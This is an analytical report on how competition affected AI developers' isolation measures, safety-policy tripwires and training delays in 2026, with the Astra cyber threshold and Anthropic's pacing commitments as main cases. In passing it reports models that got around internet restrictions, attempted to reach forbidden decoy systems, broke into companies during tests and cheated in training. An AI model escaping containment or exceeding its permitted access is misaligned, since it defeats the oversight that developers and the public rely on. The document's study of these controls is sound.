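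Some evidence points the other way. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of cheating. In April, before it knew about any of the incidents, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and began a company-wide security effort. These would be odd choices for a company that put speed above everything else. Anthropic also learned from a close rival. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic used details OpenAI had shared to design its simulations. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, have often failed to learn from each other's accidents.

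### What it costs to restore isolation

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that stronger isolation had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." Some work stayed on hold until staff could move it to a safer environment, with priority given to safety research. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI staff had spoken publicly about slowing down tests during the upgrade. Both companies also paused some training.

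OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely. Overhead that large could drive customers to a rival if they noticed it, but much of it comes from internal training and testing, which customers do not see. It hurts the company mainly by leaving less computing power for research.

Staff are the other large expense. Brockman said OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to security. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work earlier in the year and paused most new product features. Late in November it announced it was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety projects. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that these staff came from the teams that make Anthropic's models more capable.

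Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also built separate, highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing some outside software with its own. The clusters are mainly meant to stop thieves from taking a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. A company has a strong competitive reason to pay for that protection, since a theft could wipe out its lead. It has less reason to pay for restrictions that keep its own model from reaching other people's computers, although some of the same restrictions can serve both purposes.

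Close competition did not make better isolation impossible, since OpenAI and Anthropic accepted these drawbacks while leading American developers were often only a few months apart. But the two companies improved isolation at the same time and after embarrassing incidents, which made either less likely to fall behind the other. One company would have found it harder to do this alone before anything had gone wrong.

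Stricter isolation can also make tests less informative. A developer that tests its model only in a sealed environment may not learn how it will behave once customers connect it to their email, files and bank accounts. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of testing with internet access against the danger.

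## Tripwires: company thresholds that were meant to stop development

Besides isolating an AI system to limit what it can reach, developers can set tripwires, which are thresholds for stopping development. Leading AI companies have adopted policies much like Bostrom's tripwires. A company names a worrying capability, tests new models for it, and promises stronger safeguards or a halt if the tests find it.

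In 2026 Anthropic withdrew the general promise to pause that it had made in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI released a model that had reached the highest danger level in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic cited competition as a reason. It is much harder to tell whether competition affected OpenAI's decision.

### A tripwire its owner can move

Bostrom's fake network port shuts a system down automatically, but a company policy relies on people at the company to write the test, run it and interpret the result, and they can also rewrite the rule.

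At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, but management makes the final decision, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows leadership to reject the group's recommendations, under the oversight of a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the company has assessed the risks adequately. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

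Anthropic's early experience shows how such a rule can change. Its first policy required a new round of tests every three months, and one round finished three days late. In October 2024, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted this and a few other lapses and extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led to rushed tests. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied a stricter security standard to a model, it decided that the standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that a few employees able to steal a model would not add much to the dangers the standard addressed.

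Both explanations are reasonable, and neither mentions rivals. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it was badly written or because it was inconvenient.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. If the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards, the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models." *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

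That commitment applied regardless of what other developers did. But Anthropic could revise the policy, and had warned that it might relax key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its promises to delay now cover only "highly capable" models. For the time being, this means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The promises also depend on competitors:

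| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
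| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or Anthropic cannot tell | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three. In the first situation, Anthropic promises to delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." The new rule therefore requires least of Anthropic when the race is closest. That is also when danger is greatest in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where a leader that can see its rivals takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

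Under the old policy, uncertainty about a model was a reason for more caution. Both promises to delay in the new policy require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so Anthropic is not bound by them when it is uncertain about its competitors.

In April, Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to clarify that it could still pause in other circumstances. In the July version, the company says it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This wording allows for caution but gives outsiders few commitments to hold the company to.

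### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic called the change a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Bostrom had described the same kind of anticipation in a country that repeals a costly tax before it has fallen behind.

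An executive gave TIME a similar reason, Semafor reported, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. These statements are much stronger evidence of competitive pressure than anything in the record of the containment failures. Anthropic also says it would delay if all its close competitors had strong safeguards, which suggests that it would accept being slowed down if they were too, but it has not yet faced that situation.

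Anthropic also had reasons besides competition for the new policy. It had found fixed lists of required safeguards too rigid, and its tests were becoming harder to interpret, a problem it would have faced even without competitors. Two weeks before the policy took effect, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on more subjective judgment than it would have liked.

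Critics objected to losing the firm limit. PC Gamer called the pause the company's defining safety promise. A board member defended more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast," an allusion to Ulysses. The comparison suits the critics better, because Ulysses had his crew bind him knowing that he would later want to steer toward the Sirens. A company that expects pressure from competitors has the same reason to commit itself in advance.

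In the autumn, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed reasons to ask what Anthropic stands for, which the blogger thezvi quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. They included the abandoned commitments and an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place." Amodei replied by citing sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and not selling to companies based in China.

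These decisions are evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety. They do not replace a promise, because rivals and regulators can't rely on decisions the company hasn't made yet. If every company also believes that it must be in first place to do safety work, each has a reason to try to overtake the others, though at most one can lead.

A promise that a company would break under pressure is not worth much, so Anthropic may have helped the public by admitting what it would not do alone. The new policy also adds checks for when Anthropic justifies a risky decision mainly by pointing to the danger from other developers' systems. Anthropic must then compare its safeguards with theirs in its public risk report, and both the board and the trust must approve the report.

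### Clauses about rivals at other companies

OpenAI made its own rule conditional in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." It set four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
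- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The second condition is valuable because it prevents a silent change. The third is weaker than it looks. Suppose a careless release creates a 5% yearly chance of a severe cyberattack, and looser safeguards at a second company would raise this to 5.5%. That company might fairly call the increase small. But if six companies loosened their safeguards in turn on the same argument, and their contributions added up, the risk would reach 8%. The fourth condition would not prevent this, because each of the six could remain slightly more careful than the developer behind the original release.

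When OpenAI introduced the clause, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it and of a separate change that made testing for political disinformation voluntary. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began to rewrite the framework in August 2026, so the clause may change or be removed.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and stated that whether the company adopted them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month had no clause about rivals' safeguards. It required Meta to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and the company could not reduce the risk. But if a rival's model had the same ability, Meta's might no longer count as uniquely enabling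 the scenario, and the threshold might not apply. Competition can therefore weaken a tripwire through the definition of danger as well as through an explicit exception.

### When each company waits for the other

A rule that depends on a rival can fail even when both companies would like to be careful. Suppose two equally advanced companies, A and B, could each spend a year on safety work before training another model. Their expected profits, after allowing for the chance of a disaster that would ruin both, are as follows:

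| | B delays | B trains now |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | $10 billion each | A gets $4 billion, B gets $8 billion |
| **A trains now** | A gets $8 billion, B gets $4 billion | $6 billion each |

Both companies do best if both delay, but A gains from delaying only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If A puts that chance at 60%, it expects $7.6 billion from delaying and $7.2 billion from training now, so it delays. Then a false rumor that B is secretly training lowers A's estimate to 40%. A now expects $6.4 billion from delaying and $6.8 billion from training, so it starts to train. B notices and does the same. Neither wanted to race, but each ends up with $6 billion instead of the $10 billion it would have had if both had delayed.

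The pause might also never begin. If each company promises to delay once it has strong evidence that the other is being careful, and neither has started, neither has the evidence it is waiting for. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could run into this problem. Under OpenAI's clause, by contrast, the company's requirements stay in force until it has confirmed that a rival was careless. This preserves more safeguards when companies know little about each other. But the clause refers to the release of a system, which everyone can see, so it would not cover a rival that uses a dangerous model only internally.

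Better information can make either rule work. If inspectors visit B and convince A that there is a 95% chance B is delaying, A expects $9.7 billion from delaying and $7.9 billion from training. If B is equally confident that A is delaying, neither has a reason to start training.

The problem is harder if a company that trains alone earns $12 billion instead of $8 billion. A then earns more by training, regardless of what it expects B to do. A conditional rule can restrain A only if B would notice and respond. Suppose A starts training on the first day, the year's profits build up evenly, and B starts as soon as it finds out. If B finds out after two months, A earns $2 billion before that and $5 billion afterward. This total of $7 billion is less than the $10 billion it would have earned by waiting. If B finds out after ten months, A earns $11 billion. Cheating is more profitable than waiting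 only if B takes more than eight months to find out. A could also wait until the final weeks to cheat, when B has little time left to respond, so a pause with a known end date is harder to maintain.

Anthropic partly recognizes that visible conduct matters. It wrote that commitments like its own may help avoid a race to the bottom if other developers also invest in "legible demonstrations" that they take safety seriously.

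### The Astra threshold

OpenAI's framework had its hardest test in August 2026. It requires safeguards before the company releases a model with High capability, and also during development if the model's capability is Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

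On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Tests over the previous few days had shown large advances, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its new controls. It also paused certain frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the new restrictions included encrypting saved copies of the model.

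OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on September 1. Two days later, and 27 days after the first warning, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them through a program for defenders.

The company had some evidence that its precautions worked. It gave Astra difficult tasks and placed decoy systems nearby that the model was not allowed to enter. Astra stayed within its task, whereas an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of comparable tests run without its usual safeguards. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with prohibited cyber activity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra may not be less dangerous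 if it can do much more with the requests it accepts.

OpenAI warned that these safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a ChatGPT user might have to review a flagged action, while for a business using Astra through its own software, the task would stop.

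The tripwire worked as a warning system. OpenAI detected the danger before release, told the public within a day, stopped some of its work and accepted restrictions that made the product less useful. These steps went beyond the token change Bostrom worried about.

The tripwire worked much less well as a limit on development. The framework did not forbid a Critical model, so the alarm changed the conditions of the release and delayed some of the work. OpenAI strengthened important protections after the alarm, when it already knew which product they were holding up, and its own leaders decided when the protections were good enough. During those weeks it was also rewriting the framework. It added costly new monitoring at the same time, which suggests that it was tightening its rules, but few people would trust a company to revise its own rules while applying them.

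OpenAI also quickly found new uses for the technology. By September 29 it had added a section to Astra's safety documentation on "dots," always-on agents powered by the model (OpenAI, 2026). On November 5 it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a separate product for cybersecurity agents, listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page. But it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

There is little direct evidence that competitors determined the four-week timetable. OpenAI did not need its clause about careless rivals, because its ordinary rules allowed a release with sufficient safeguards. It would have wanted income from Astra even without competitors. Close rivals would have made a long delay more expensive, but OpenAI could have made the same decision because it was confident in the safeguards. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know whether OpenAI's leaders discussed rivals when they set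 the date, or overruled staff who wanted more time.

### A threshold for automated research

In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had reached its threshold for AI-assisted research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. It had already changed the definition twice that year. In April it explained that it meant the pace of overall progress, not the productivity of individual researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI made research much faster than it would otherwise have been but the pace of overall progress was constant or slowing.

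Anthropic had a plausible reason for the July change. If other obstacles grow as quickly as AI's contribution, progress may continue at its old speed. But the change meant that heavy reliance on AI to do research would not by itself trigger the rule.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, questioned Anthropic's reading of the test. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a second METR study found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded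 from the study and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Five days after METR published both studies, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based this claim on the company's rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before the filing, the safety documentation for Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though this assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the documentation concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole. But a tripwire that depends on forecasts requires far more judgment than a fake network port does.

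Competition also limited how well outsiders could check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason makes sense in a race, and also for safety if it stops rivals from catching up by careless means. However, those rivals also cannot see for themselves how dangerous Anthropic's research has become or whether the company is showing restraint. Explaining why a company has crossed a threshold may require revealing some of its methods, while confirming that it has halted development would not.

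For this threshold, version 3.0 committed Anthropic to stronger security research, thorough records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and outside review, but not to stopping development. The promise to delay applies if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all its close competitors are demonstrably safe, and either would probably be hard to establish while OpenAI was so close. Later that month, Anthropic postponed its next model's training by six weeks, but Amodei described this as a precaution and not a response to a particular risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

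Anthropic now doubts that thresholds for individual models are enough. Its October roadmap suggests that rules against releasing dangerous models may need to be combined with measures that address the speed of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Every model a company builds could pass its tests, and the company could still develop new ones faster than anyone can study them.

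## Slow deployment: the delays and pauses of 2026 and what they cost

Slow deployment means delaying the training, internal use or release of an AI system so that people can study its risks first. The developer mainly loses time, which makes slow deployment the control measure most vulnerable to competition. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all held systems back. Most of the delays lasted weeks, and the companies kept selling other models in the meantime.

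### The delays in order

| When | What the company held back | Trigger | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: Claude Mythos, with restricted access from April | Concern about what the finished model could do | About four months | Sales of other Claude models |
| August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models | The Hugging Face break-in and the warning about Astra | Two weeks, but until August 28 for its largest planned run | Work on Astra under stricter controls |
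| August | Anthropic: its riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | The three break-ins it found in July | Several weeks | Less risky training |
| September | OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | A model in training got around internet restrictions | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Released products |
| Late September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Unauthorized behavior in internal tests | No new release date | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
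| November | Anthropic: training of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | No specific incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks for the training | Sales of released models |

Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on September 30, 9to5Google and Business Today reported.

The longest of these delays was Anthropic's holding back of Mythos, a model that already existed. In October, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. OpenAI's pauses were shorter or open-ended, and each followed a warning or a failure. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) traced the September pause to an internal model that had bypassed safeguards to reach the internet. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces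 delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that OpenAI researchers had raised the concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

Postponing the training of a new model delays new abilities, whereas holding back a finished model may not slow a company's research at all. Keeping a model from the public prevents customers from misusing it, but the company's staff can still use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. Anthropic has partly addressed this problem by also delaying the full internal use of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

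The two kinds of delay also cost different amounts. In June, the policy writer Dean Ball pointed out that a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). Ball was arguing against government limits on who may use new models, but his point also applies to a voluntary delay. If the profitable period lasts three months and rivals do not wait, a developer that holds a finished model for six weeks loses almost half of that period. A developer that postpones training loses the same time but hasn't yet spent the training money, although it may still have to pay for computers it has already ordered.

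### Anthropic's announcement of November 30

On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic was already doing on its own. The company had delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

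As a third step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to make future models more capable.

Anthropic was still launching products. According to Tech Trenches, it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The pause on general releases covers models that customers were still waiting for, and the training delay will not affect customers until the next generation is due.

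Much of the extra time goes to the security work and staff transfers that followed the containment failures. Mathur adds that Anthropic is checking its training tasks and pretraining data for material that could harm the model's alignment. Before using major new algorithms in training, it also assesses whether they are safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting models. These checks address a known weakness, since in the spring the company was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. Correcting the data is also far easier before a large training run than afterward.

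Amodei presented the company's steps as an example for others, in line with Anthropic's idea of a race to the top. He denied that a race to the top means building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. In his main example of how good practice spreads, Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic. He wrote that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

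He also admitted that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. But he added in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. That weakens the case some at Anthropic have made for staying in front no matter what.

Recruitment could plausibly encourage other companies to publish safety research or admit outside evaluators. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI quickly promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators after Amodei's September essay. A delay is harder to spread this way because a rival that doesn't copy it gains six weeks.

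### How the 14-day wait would work

The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, in the full version without any human involvement. Amodei wrote that models cannot do this yet but might be able to soon. He compared a compulsory wait to the control rods that prevent a runaway nuclear reaction, and recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

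A two-week delay will make little difference to the present pace of research. Suppose a new model lets Anthropic's researchers work 20% faster than its predecessor did. In 14 days with the old model, they do work that would have taken just under 12 days with the new one, so they lose a little over two days.

A delay would matter much more if a model could build its successor without help. If each generation took a week to build, there could be 52 in a year without delays, but only 17 with a 14-day wait after each one.

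| Wait after each model | Research time lost per model, if the new model makes research 20% faster | Generations per year, if a model can build its successor in a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 52 |
| 14 days | 2.3 days | 17 |
| 60 days | 10 days | 5 |
| 90 days | 15 days | 4 |

This is an attractive design for a control measure in a competitive industry. A company gives up little while progress still depends mainly on people, and the rule automatically becomes stricter as research becomes more automated. But the company's competitive disadvantage also grows. A company limited to 17 generations a year would quickly fall behind a rival that produced 52, and its incentive to abandon the rule would then be strongest.

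Anthropic also decides what the rule covers. The rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as such work and what counts as capabilities research. Some projects are both. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is useful for safety, but it also makes the model better at long research tasks. Anthropic must also judge whether a model advances the frontier, so several modest improvements in a row might never trigger the wait.

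The Tech Trenches article compares the rule to the written instructions its author gives his own AI coding agents. One agent twice did something that those instructions prohibited in capital letters. He trusts software that blocks an action more than a written rule against it. Anthropic could apply this by removing a new model from its research systems for two weeks instead of telling staff not to use it.

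Fourteen days is probably also too short to discover how a new model misbehaves. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its three break-ins. Tests designed to find misbehavior could be much quicker, but the wait helps only if the company uses it to run them.

### What six weeks cost

Amodei called the training delay "very substantial," according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of financial commentary. He said that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay is 46% of a three-month lead but only 12% to 23% of the lead over China, so the main competitive danger comes from other American companies.

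Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, gives a similar result. The best score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year, or 1.6 to 1.7 points in six weeks. In September 2026 the top two developers were about 2 points apart. If a six-week delay pushed back a developer's next model by the full six weeks, the developer could therefore lose nearly as many points as separated first place from second.

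The actual loss is probably smaller. Engineers can improve their methods while they wait, and a run that begins in January can use better data than one that begins in November. Part of the delay may also disappear if later stages of training go faster. But if the staff Anthropic moved to safety projects stay there, the effect on its research could last longer than six weeks.

The financial cost is even less certain. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the company's share prospectus, puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. A deliberately high estimate assumes that this growth would have continued, that it depends entirely on new models, and that every future model arrives six weeks late. Revenue at any later date would then be about 16% lower than without the delay, or about $2.7 billion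 a quarter at the third-quarter level.

Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was only about $1.8 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported the company's warning to investors that its customers mostly pay for what they use, while much of its infrastructure has a fixed cost. A fall in revenue would therefore reduce profit by nearly the same amount, and under these assumptions the delay could wipe out the profit.

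Anthropic could easily afford a six-week delay. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, which brought in another $81 billion. Since new models account for only part of its growth, the true loss should be well below $2.7 billion a quarter, unless customers leave and don't come back. But the company also had roughly $800 billion of computing commitments, so a delay long enough to stop its growth would endanger the whole business.

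Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period in which customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic still grew 45% in those three months, so it seems a company can survive a few months in second place.

### Google's releases and the stock market

Google did the least publicly to slow down. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and November 18. Google said the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on a prominent index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement." When Amodei called for limits on recursive self-improvement, one reaction contrasted his request for government help with Google's apparent progress toward such self-improvement.

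Chinese developers had little encouragement to slow down either. The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins."

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, the day after Google released Neon, and the company's value reached $2 trillion that day. Scripps News reported that it had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. In the week before Amodei's essay, the shares fell below the $83 investors had paid in the initial sale. AI companies' shares were falling in general, and a new stock often moves sharply in its first days, so the fall does not show that Neon had taken Anthropic's customers.

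The essay appeared on a Monday, and the shares closed that day at $106.45, up 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise added roughly $200 billion to the company's value. But the stock was also joining MSCI's global indexes at the close of trading, which forced index funds to buy it, according to Tech Trenches. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the essay and the six-week training delay.

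Changes in customer spending would be better evidence than share prices, though not over a single day. Many customers try a new model when it comes out and then return to the one they know, while a large business may take months to switch. Neon also provides no evidence of what the training delay cost, because the model that Anthropic postponed would not have been on sale in November anyway. That cost will come later, when customers have to choose between the postponed model's predecessor and whatever Google and OpenAI are selling by then. Anthropic could lose customers sooner because of the pause on general releases.

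### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had also disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, published on October 26, five weeks before the essay. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic wrote that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new frontier base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. It also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue.

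Tech Trenches treats this as the delay that Amodei announced in November. This is reasonable, since both concern the pretraining of a frontier model and the lengths are compatible, though Anthropic might have meant two different models. If there was only one delay, Anthropic decided on it more than three weeks before Google released Neon and before its own shares began trading, so neither event can have been the reason.

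In October the delay was described as a risk that investors should know about, and its stated purpose was to stop theft. In November it was presented as an example of responsible conduct, and Amodei added a second purpose, improving alignment. The weights are Anthropic's most valuable property, so a purely commercial company might also accept a six-week delay to protect them. Delaying to improve alignment is better evidence of restraint, because more of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

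Anthropic warned in its prospectus that other AI companies might not adopt similar safety measures, so its own precautions could leave some dangers in place, NDTV Profit reported. Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply Anthropic's computing infrastructure while selling AI models of their own, and they could favor their own products in price or in access to computers. If Anthropic's models fall behind Google's, it may therefore also have less bargaining power to get the computers it needs to catch up.

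Anthropic told investors that using AI to build AI could pass flaws from existing models to new ones, and that such flaws might be "difficult to detect or remediate," according to CBS News. Boston 25 News reported that the company's warning that development could outrun its safety measures also applied to this practice, because its models already contribute to its research.

Yet Anthropic also wants this kind of research to succeed. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that "closing the loop," or recursive self-improvement, was the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. In November Amodei called the full version, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do." The statements are compatible if Anthropic intends to automate most of its research and keep people in charge of the rest. But then it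 would be asking for a limit on the process it expects to decide the competition. Such a limit would hurt Anthropic badly unless it applied to every other company too, in which case it might not hurt Anthropic at all.

Mowshowitz also thought the prospectus showed that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The delay and the 14-day wait are small exceptions to that forecast. They also go beyond the company's policy, which probably does not require it to delay while its rivals are this close.

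### Why the companies waited

OpenAI paused mainly in response to incidents and dangerous test results. Each pause began within weeks after such an event, and OpenAI tied the end of its September pause to better safeguards. Competition did not prevent these pauses. It may have made OpenAI more eager to end them, but the dates alone are not enough to tell.

Amodei denied that an incident, or even a credible concern about one, had caused the November delay. If that is true, there was no hidden emergency. But Anthropic could still have delayed because it had raised its standards in response to the events of the summer, which had shown how weak its isolation and training checks were.

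Incidents do not always lead to a long delay, however. In September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, KTVU reported. Google limited access to Argon at first, but was rolling out other Gemini 4 models within a month of the disclosure. It may have slowed down in ways outsiders cannot see. If it did not, two of the companies with similar failures chose to deploy at different speeds, and factors besides the failures affected that choice.

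Skeptics suspect a commercial motive. Alberto found that some people saw Amodei's September essay as a marketing ploy before the share sale. Tech Trenches has a similar suspicion about the November essay, and observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic alone also decides when it is satisfied.

The timing doesn't fit well with the view that the delay was simply marketing, though. Anthropic raised its $81 billion before it publicly presented the delay as an achievement. Until then, it had mentioned the delay among the things that might put investors off. Even Tech Trenches accepts that something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Anthropic's reputation for caution does help it recruit staff and win customers, but Amodei openly describes that as part of his strategy. Companies in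 a competitive market are more likely to maintain restraint if they also benefit from it.

Critics who worry more about safety consider the steps too small. In his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei hoped that slowing down might buy "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Six weeks is about 6% to 12% of that. And since it delays only one company, it might not postpone dangerous AI at all if Google or OpenAI builds it first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is running two races at once, encouraging others to be more careful but also to build superintelligence faster. He thinks the standard of care at the "top" is still far too low to make this worthwhile.

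The clearest sign of competitive pressure is that Amodei recommends a longer wait for everyone than his company adopted alone. If Anthropic trained four frontier models a year and each made research 20% faster, it would lose about nine days of research a year to the 14-day wait. With a 60-to-90-day wait, it would lose 40 to 60 days, about as much as from the training delay, and the loss would recur every year. Amodei called the shorter wait an experiment and said it might get longer, so caution about an untested rule could explain part of the difference. But he clearly thinks the longer wait is practical for a company like his if its rivals have to wait too.

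## Attempts to bind all developers at once

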